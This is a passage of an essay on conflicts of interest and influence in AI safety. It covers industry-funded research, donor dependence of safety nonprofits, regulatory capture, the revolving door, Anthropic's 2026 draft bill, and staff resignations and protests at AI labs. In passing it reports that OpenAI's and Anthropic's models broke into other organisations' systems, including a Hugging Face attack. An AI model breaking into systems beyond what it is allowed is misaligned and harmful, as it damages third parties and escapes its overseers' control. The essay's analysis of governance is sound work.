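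Control over data gives technology companies further influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. A company can also study its own products privately and publish only the results it likes.

They give an example from Meta, which owns Facebook. In one internal study of well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as statistically significant if the p-value, the chance of getting a result at least that strong by luck, was below 10%. A later study with academics, on Facebook's effect on the 2020 US election, found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 1.5%. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the threshold Meta had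 used for benefits.

The correction was legitimate, because a study that tests many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance. The complaint is about using a strict standard for harms and a loose one for benefits. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues from a few examples, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does show how a reader might accept every calculation in a set of studies and still be misled.

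Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the election collaboration from outside, called it "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. The phrase describes METR's position at OpenAI fairly well.

Undisclosed interests also matter in policy debates. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a 2024 article that called for strong evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that such rules might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but still didn't name those affiliations. Readers should have been told about these ties, even though the ties don't make the argument wrong. Nor do they fully explain it, since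 12 other authors signed the same text.

### Whether safety nonprofits can criticise their funders

Most AI safety nonprofits don't take money from the companies they study, but many rely on the same few donors, especially Coefficient Giving. Applicants it rejects may have few other funders to turn to, so even those it has never rejected have reason to guess what it likes.

Some of the donors have also invested in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient, took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led that round, and he is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. This is a much weaker connection than a factory paying its own auditor, but METR's ban on donations from company employees doesn't cover it.

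Critics in the effective altruism movement worry more about what will happen now that Anthropic's staff can sell shares. At the offer price of $83, the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are worth about $109 billion. If they gave away 2% of that each year and a quarter of those donations went to AI safety, the field would receive about $550 million a year, almost as much as all the grants Manifund listed for 2025. The pledges don't require any of the money to go to AI safety, but even a small part could make the founders the field's largest donors.

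Donors could shift the field away from criticising Anthropic without telling any nonprofit to avoid it. Suppose half of the field's funding goes to groups that want to help companies develop AI safely, and half goes to groups that want governments to stop them. If donors who made their money at Anthropic find the first kind more sensible, its funding might grow by 30% a year while the other kind's grows by 10%. After five years, the first kind would have about 70% of the money. This is the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, with donors in place of companies.

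Nonprofits can become dependent on donors even when the donors are sincere. Many of the people who now have Anthropic shares thought AI was dangerous long before the shares were worth anything, so it would be strange to treat their interest in safety as a product of their wealth. They are entitled to fund what they believe in. The important question is whether a nonprofit they fund could conclude that Anthropic should stop training new models and still pay its staff the following year.

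Money from people with a stake in AI companies does not always stop recipients from criticizing those companies. Tallinn, who owns part of Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His stake did not stop him from supporting people who wanted to slow the company down. The Center for AI Safety had received millions of dollars from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, before it accused Anthropic, the day before the company's listing, of exploiting its reputation for safety. Anthropic's own staff also disagree with one another, and some may fund its critics. These examples don't show what happens to smaller groups with no reputation and only one donor.

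Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic. The disclosure let readers judge the grant, but it didn't help groups competing for the same money. Recusal, in which a grantmaker with a conflict takes no part in the decision, would go further, but it works less well when most of the grantmakers know people at the company or when the conflict is the donor's own.

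METR goes further by refusing the money. A small nonprofit may not be able to afford this, and METR can partly because it has support from foundations outside the AI safety field. Pooled funds make such a rule harder to apply. If an Anthropic employee gives to a fund and the fund's managers later choose METR, it isn't clear whether METR has accepted a donation from the employee.

Grant records could help show whether the critics are right. Researchers could take groups of similar size and record whether each had publicly called for binding limits on AI companies before Anthropic's listing. If funding for the groups that had done so grew more slowly afterwards, and the difference came mainly from donors with Anthropic shares, that would be evidence of selection. To look for belief change, researchers could compare what the same groups published about Anthropic before and after their first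 large grant from those donors. They would need to include groups that closed, because a survey of existing groups would miss any that shut down after losing their funding for being too critical.

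## Whether people who work on AI policy are captured

Nonprofits can criticise an AI company, but only a government can compel it to change. Officials who write and enforce rules for AI don't depend on AI companies for their pay, but they may depend on them for technical information or their next job. Elected politicians may also want campaign money from these companies.

Suppose Ines leaves the evaluator for a government department, where she drafts rules on how companies must test their models. If her rules are weaker than the ones she used to argue for, the companies may have captured her, but she may also have learned something that changed her mind, or lost an argument with a minister.

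### How to tell capture from ordinary influence

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and benefit from it. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each established company but costs each member of the public very little. The companies therefore have good reason to pay for lobbying and campaigns, while voters have little reason to find out what the rule does. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto the main national routes since 1938.

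In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the law professor James Kwak described a less deliberate process, in which officials' beliefs change. He argued that officials adopt an industry's positions more readily if they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially. American financial regulators could have come to share bankers' faith in lightly regulated markets without any bribe or job offer.

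Kwak's chapter appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who thought that scholars were too quick to diagnose capture. People who dislike a rule often assume that an industry bought it. Carpenter and Moss want an investigator to show three things:

- what policy would serve the public, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it
- that actual policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted
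- that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has only reduced the benefits of regulation.

This test guards against false accusations, but it can miss the process Kwak describes. If officials pick up an industry's outlook at conferences and dinners, there may be no plan for an investigator to find. So failing to prove capture doesn't show that officials are judging independently.

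### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in early 2024. The experts worked in Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

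| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
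| Media capture | Influence journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |

According to a former congressional staffer, one way companies set the agenda is by arguing about technical details, which they like to do because they have the best data. An official who argues on those terms, the staffer said, will feel that she is "just losing". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, provides a current example of selective information. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

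The interviews record what experts believed, so they can't show how much any channel changed policy. A channel that works in private could be powerful but get few mentions. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence.

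Most were more worried about weak rules than about the strict, anti-competitive rules in Stigler's theory. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

Companies sometimes ask for regulation. The former staffer suspected that they want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too. Anthropic, which already published a safety policy, gave a similar reason for endorsing California's SB 53. It said that without a legal requirement, companies might have growing incentives to cut back. Such a requirement serves Anthropic's interests, but a company that sincerely hoped to escape a race in which everyone cuts corners would want it too. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence either way about whether the rule is good.

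### The revolving door

Three studies of other fields give a better idea of what happens when officials move into the industry they dealt with.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen examined lobbyists who had previously worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by 24% and did not recover. Their knowledge of Congress had not changed, so their clients had apparently been paying for access to the senator. The fall was larger when the departing politician was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. The study shows that clients value connections, but not that the clients got the laws they wanted.

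Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that some were of lower quality.

But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found nearly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US financial law. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later left for private firms had generally been tougher while in government, measured by outcomes such as the damages they won and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. In Washington, however, there were some signs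 of leniency.

Both results can hold because the employers wanted different things from the people they hired. A lenient patent examiner does a direct favour for a firm that may hire her, and one generous decision among thousands is hard to notice. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who knows how to win these cases, and a government lawyer can best show that by winning them. Tough enforcement also gives law firms more clients. Another possible explanation for the SEC result is that the best lawyers both win more cases and get more job offers, even if the prospect of a job doesn't affect how hard they work.

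A government tester of AI models, such as Ines, resembles the SEC lawyer in some ways. If she finds a serious flaw that a company's own staff missed, she has shown the skill the company pays for. An official who decides which models a rule covers is closer to the patent examiner. She can help a future employer by narrowing a definition, and few people outside the industry would notice. We should therefore worry more about companies hiring rule writers than about them hiring testers.

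Wei and colleagues report that two of their experts independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. His position changed along with his interests, but the case doesn't show that he favoured AI companies while in government.

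People have moved in both directions between the companies and the government AI institutes. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who had both worked at OpenAI, took senior posts at the UK institute. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, joined the US one in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, who had set up the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The British committee that reviews such appointments told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

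These moves create opportunities for capture, but there is no public evidence that either institute softened a finding for a past or future employer. The institutes also had few other places to find people who understood frontier models. The US institute's reliance on voluntary cooperation may be a bigger problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind could stop taking part if they disliked its findings. A House draft bill from June 2026 would have established the institute in law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

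### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's attempt to influence AI policy in 2026 is unusually well documented. In June, the company published a framework for regulating advanced AI (Anthropic, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, but the two differ in several ways.

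| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate models | Government should develop standards and explore licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| How to prevent lenient evaluations | Options include pooled funding, ratings and random assignment | Companies can pay evaluators, but not for a particular result |
| How to stop a dangerous model | Several options, only some of which need a court | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
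| When federal law overrides state law | Only if it is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | It overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identifies two main weaknesses in the draft. Because evaluators would not need licences, they would compete to offer companies the easiest and cheapest audit. And a court deciding whether to block a model would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators.

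The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. That omission matters less than it may seem, because the department would already have had to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Calvin had a stronger objection about the states, which the draft appeared to stop from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. At the time, eight states were suing OpenAI and seeking an order against further testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

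Another common criticism was that the government could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that a model likely to kill a few people would not meet this threshold. But Anthropic took these numbers from California law, and the June House draft used them too, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to lower the standard. The threshold may well be too high, since the Hugging Face break-in would not have reached it.

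Some critics gave the company partial credit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. He considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but it had better provisions on company security and let a court halt a model that a company used only internally.

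Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days, and thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that didn't limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. He said courts had to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but accepted that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. He also promised to revise the language on state law.

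Anthropic had reason to fear that the federal government would abuse its power. The Trump administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. That fear could explain why the draft required a court order and gave the Commerce Department so little power to write rules, but it doesn't explain the limits on the states. A company worried only about the federal government would presumably want other authorities to remain able to act when Washington wouldn't.

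Anthropic was also giving California different advice. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* describes a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October, the day before the leak. In it, Anthropic recommended that government be able to ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk. On Calvin's reading, the federal draft would have taken that power away from California.

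Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to apply to the draft because the public interest is disputed. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, avoided this problem by using Anthropic's own standard. He pointed out that the draft was weaker than the June framework, so by that standard it should not have overridden any state law. Outside groups have proposed similar standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would also require a strong federal system before Congress limited the states, and would let private evaluators take part only with government approval.

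Anthropic clearly acted to influence policy, and it had already spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But Congress hasn't passed the draft, so there is no policy change to attribute to the company. The House has since moved in the opposite direction. On 19 November, Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act would become a minimum standard, leaving stricter state laws in force.

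A Senate bill may come closer to meeting the test. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, summarising a report by Punchbowl, says disagreements with Anthropic put a bipartisan agreement on hold. The company objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to stop models, but also pushed for public disclosure of risks, which would have made the bill stricter. If the account is right, one company had enough influence to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader supported. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and the bill could have stalled anyway because Congress was about to leave for the elections.

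Anthropic's position changed a great deal in the following weeks. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests, and that states remain free to pass stricter laws, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. He also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, which is longer than the 14-day wait Anthropic plans to try.

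The critics may have persuaded him, but the elections could also explain the change. Democrats had won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and a bill overriding stricter state laws no longer had much chance of passing. Amodei had earlier defended the company's motives by listing steps that disadvantaged it, including its support for SB 53 and for export controls. Thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei acknowledged a critic could find an ulterior motive for each.

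It is even harder to tell whether the staff who wrote the draft were captured. They may have thought it was the best law this Congress would pass, they may have wanted a stronger one and lost the argument, or they may have come to see what suited Anthropic as good for the country. The text would have been the same in all three cases. An earlier internal draft, or a note of what they would have asked for with no political limits, would help to show whether they compromised or changed their beliefs.

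### What the companies have won and lost

Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants federal law to replace state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal specified this part far more fully than how anyone would measure danger or assess models. Lawmakers also proposed limits on state law in the June House draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought those limits would make it do more harm than good.

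The industry has lost several of these fights. In 2025 it backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked him to veto it.

Colorado offers stronger evidence of industry influence. The state passed an AI law in 2024, which Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, says the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The Colorado case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test than anything Anthropic has done, because the law changed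 and a company had acted to stop the old one. But the state was also under pressure from the federal government, and it might have replaced the law for other reasons.

AI companies sometimes disagree about legislation, which makes it harder for them to capture a legislature. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported a state safety bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed.

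They have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, launched in 2025 with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into its own political effort and later withdrew $25 million of it.

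Money like this could influence politicians who never receive any. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that many elected officials took an earlier spending announcement by Andreessen Horowitz as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target, there is no donation to trace. Researchers could look for politicians who stopped supporting AI rules after a committee announced its targets, and compare them with politicians in similar districts whom the committee had ignored.

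The elections suggest that the money had limited influence. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Stigler's theory implies that companies tend to have most influence over issues that voters ignore, and AI is no longer one of them. Companies may have more influence over details that few voters will hear about, such as who licenses an evaluator.

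### Whether the safety community has too much influence

Some critics think the AI safety community has itself captured policy. In 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Critics objected that the fellowships brought one donor's worries about AI into the offices writing the rules.

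The funder of a fellowship can influence policy through selection, without telling anyone what to think. A congressional office with no budget for a technical specialist gets one for free, and the funder helps decide who is available. Company money can shape academic research in the same way. This influence can be harmful even when the donor is a charity, though a company usually has more money to gain from the result.

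There is less research on this kind of influence than on the industry's. Wei was a policy fellow at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. This connection is relevant because the interviews concern outside influence on policy, but it doesn't discredit them.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued more broadly that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its own power. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, and tries to shape regulation. Ngo argued that outsiders will resist this because they can't verify the community's motives, and what they see looks much like any other group trying to gain power. Their resistance may defeat policies that were good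 on their merits. He didn't claim that the community's members were selfish or that their strategies were necessarily wrong. He recommended that the community put more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public, and into finding people who are competent rather than people who share its views.

Stigler's theory gives another reason for suspicion. A requirement to license evaluators, which many safety advocates wanted from Anthropic, would also protect established evaluators from new competitors. Advocates can reply that without licences, companies would choose the most lenient evaluators. Both could be true, so it matters who sets the licensing standards and whether a new organisation could meet them.

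Capture is as hard to prove here by Carpenter and Moss's test as it was for Anthropic. Safety groups intended to influence policy, and some laws have moved toward what they wanted. But their critics still have to show that these laws are worse for the public and that the groups caused them. One donor's fellowships can hardly explain the opposition to the 2025 moratorium, much of which came from outside these groups. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists as opponents more than 140 civil society groups, dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general, and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

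Fellowships could still have influenced the details of bills, where a single well-placed adviser matters most. Fellowship programmes could help outsiders check this by publishing which office hosted each fellow and which bills the fellow worked on. Researchers could then compare those offices with others that asked for a fellow but didn't get one.

Safety researchers have also influenced Congress publicly. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that the warnings Jacob Coxon gave when leaving Anthropic alarmed some lawmakers while senators were working on a safety bill. This is closer to what Ngo recommended, because anyone could read and dispute the warnings.

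## When resignation, protest and joint action change what companies do

Jacob Coxon's warnings reached Congress partly because he had quit his job to make them, but he also gave up whatever say he had in what Anthropic did next. Suppose Ines is back in her first job at a frontier AI company. The executives have read and rejected her memo, and the launch is two weeks away. She has to decide whether she can do more by resigning or by staying to argue.

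### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which gave poor service even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about service switched to lorries, so the railway kept the ones who complained least. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers put little pressure on it to improve.

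An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. If its ten most worried testers leave, executives hear fewer objections and can hire ten people who worry less. But while the testers are still there, the threat that they will leave can give their objections more weight. An executive who believes Ines's whole team will resign may delay the launch to keep them. Hirschman thought loyalty helped, because loyal members stay long enough to argue and others take their threats to leave more seriously.

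Hirschman also described how staying could go wrong. Some officials who opposed the Vietnam War became the recognised dissenters in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues listened politely, knew in advance what they would say, and discounted it. He added that people in this position can find it harder to leave as the organisation gets worse, because they become more convinced that it needs them. Someone who expects her company to cause a catastrophe is especially likely to reason this way.

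A believable threat to leave can also win a different concession from the one sought. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely recounts that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence the company built. The board met once, in 2015. Two years later, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after it raised pay and share awards for them and their staff. Google kept them without giving them the independence they had asked for.

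### What one person adds by staying

Suppose Ines's company will soon make a critical safety decision. If she stays, there is a 25% chance that it will choose the cautious option. If she leaves, her likely replacement will worry a little less about safety, and the chance will be 22%. Staying therefore adds three percentage points, although Ines may feel that leaving would lose all 25.

Her work also helps the company build more powerful models sooner. Even some safety research does this, because methods that make a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell. Suppose her work brings dangerous models forward by ten days, and her replacement's would bring them forward by six. Suppose too that a cautious decision would lower the risk of a catastrophe by four percentage points, and that each lost day of preparation raises that risk by 0.02 points.

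| | If Ines stays | If she is replaced | Difference | Effect of staying on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cautious decision | 25% | 22% | 3 points | −0.12 points |
| Faster development | 10 days | 6 days | 4 days | +0.08 points |

On these invented numbers, staying lowers the risk by 0.04 points. If her replacement would bring dangerous models forward by only three days, the difference would be seven days, and staying would raise the risk by 0.02 points.

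People can easily apply replaceability to only one side of this calculation. An employee may say that someone else would do the engineering anyway, while taking full credit for her influence on safety. A critic can make the opposite mistake by blaming her for all ten days.

The table also leaves out anything Ines might achieve by leaving. If a public resignation had a 1% chance of causing a change that lowered the risk by ten points, it would lower the risk by 0.1 points on average, more than twice as much as staying. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and Ines could justify whichever choice she already prefers by changing them slightly.

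A group's influence also depends on whether its members leave or threaten to leave. If 50 worried employees left together, the company might struggle to find replacements who cared about safety, and the chance of a cautious decision could fall to 10%. If the same 50 credibly threatened to leave unless the company was cautious, the chance might rise to 50%. So far, staff have achieved more through joint threats than through individual resignations.

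### Protests and resignations since 2018

| Case | What staff wanted | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | An end to Google's work on a Pentagon contract | Thousands of Google employees | Google did not renew the contract |
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Altman's return and the board's resignation | More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees | Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left |
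| Resignations of Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026 | Hitzig opposed advertising in ChatGPT, and Sharma made no specific demand | Two people, acting separately | No known change |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development | More than 1,300 employees of several companies | Partial pauses in August, which also followed serious incidents |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | He warned against racing to superintelligence but made no single demand | One person, then colleagues who were staying | Amodei's essay, four or five days later |

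Project Maven used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Andrias describes how Google employees circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. They wanted Google to give up one contract, which it could do without changing its main business. But the Pentagon continued the project. According to Lovely, Palantir took over the contract, and the military later used Maven to run Anthropic's AI in classified work.

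Similar protests failed in 2026. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work. Google still gave the Pentagon permission to use its AI for "any lawful use". OpenAI, Microsoft and several others did the same. Google had more to lose by refusing than in 2018. The Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on limits, and several competitors were willing to take Google's place. The protesters had also seen Google fire 50 employees in 2024 for protesting against a contract with Israel.

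The 2023 letter at OpenAI is the clearest example of joint action working, but the staff used it against the directors, who were legally responsible for the company's mission. Almost all the staff signed it, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the directors had to take their threat to leave seriously. The employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. Many may have sincerely thought the directors had acted badly. Still, joint action favors what most of the staff want, and safety staff are a small minority at every large AI company.

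The resignations of February 2026 carried no such threat. Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people tell it about their health, relationships and work, and she feared that OpenAI would learn to exploit this. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes her warning that the company could shape users' behaviour in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". OpenAI had pledged to label advertisements clearly and keep private conversations from advertisers, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* Her essay gave readers a reason to doubt that these measures were enough, but OpenAI's executives faced no deadline and had no group of employees to negotiate with.

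Sharma asked for even less. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes the letter he posted on 9 February as cryptic and notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Fifteen days later, Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the previous policy's pledge to pause. His departure didn't prevent this, though it isn't clear that he was trying to.

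One person can win a concession when the demand is narrow and refusing it would embarrass the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which helped make the company drop its threat to take away former employees' shares. This was a much smaller concession than delaying a model would have been.

Staff may also have influenced the companies' political spending. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) relays an Axios report on the influence of elite researchers. The report cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans to spend a further $25 million. He could have had other reasons, such as doubts about whether the money was having much effect.

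All these cases became public, which makes them a biased sample. An executive who gives in to a team's private threat has no reason to announce it, and a team whose threat fails may not want to publicize it either.

### From Coxon's post to Amodei's essay

The reaction to Coxon's resignation makes it seem, at first, the best evidence that one person can move the whole industry. He announced it on X on Monday 7 September 2026, according to Nolan, or on Tuesday 8 September, according to PBS. Anthropic researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported him, and a third, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". By Wednesday he was explaining his fears on CNN, Zeteo reports, and his post had passed 115 million views.

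People inside the companies reacted just as quickly. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger quote a message that an Anthropic employee sent to colleagues: "Jacob took the group chat public." Some AI workers urged top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors.

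On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of models." He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others to act. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", as Wiblin notes. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with the essay.

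Amodei's essay followed the post by four or five days, but both could have been responses to the same events. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. The July letter had already called for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which is very close to the essay's title. Both companies had paused some of their work before Coxon resigned. Amodei may have started writing in August, and he would have had good reasons to publish the essay even if Coxon had stayed.

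Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at frontier AI companies since 2023. The earlier ones had much less effect, so the act of resigning can hardly explain the reaction. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that the Hugging Face attack and recent AI breakthroughs had already made the public anxious, and that Coxon did not foresee the reaction when he resigned. If so, another researcher who resigned the same week could have set off much the same debate.

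Support from people who kept their jobs probably mattered too. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told her that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Anthropic could easily have answered this concern if it had come from Coxon alone, but it was harder to dismiss once the company's own alignment science lead had said that it had no plan for superintelligence. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit gave the people who stayed an occasion to use their voice, and Anthropic lost little internal criticism when he left.

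Dated drafts of the essay would help show how much difference Coxon made. If the commitment to outside evaluators was already in an August draft, he may have brought publication forward by a few weeks at most. If Amodei added it on 10 September after meeting worried staff, Coxon and his colleagues deserve much more of the credit.

### Whether worried staff should leave

Some people who fear AI advise against taking any job at a frontier AI company. They argue that such a company mainly speeds up progress toward machines nobody knows how to control. On their view, most of its safety work helps it continue, either by making models more useful or by making the company look responsible. A recruit who hopes to steer the company would have to reach a position of influence without losing her own judgement, and then persuade colleagues to act against their commercial interests. If she plans to raise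 the alarm later, she may get only one chance, because even a company that can't legally fire a whistleblower can keep her away from sensitive work.

An employee may wait for an unmistakable sign of danger that never comes. If each new model is slightly more worrying than the last, no particular week will seem like the right time to speak up.

These arguments are strongest for junior people who have not yet joined. Someone who already leads a team at Anthropic has influence that a recruit can only hope to gain, and she can expect more attention if she resigns. Wiblin wants such people to object loudly and, in some cases, quit. He argues that AI is moving so fast that governments often won't have time to act, so the companies need to fear immediate public outrage. He urged Anthropic's staff to oppose the company's draft federal bill and said its policy team would probably listen if staff kept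 up the pressure. Amodei later moved toward the critics' position, though not necessarily because of pressure from staff.

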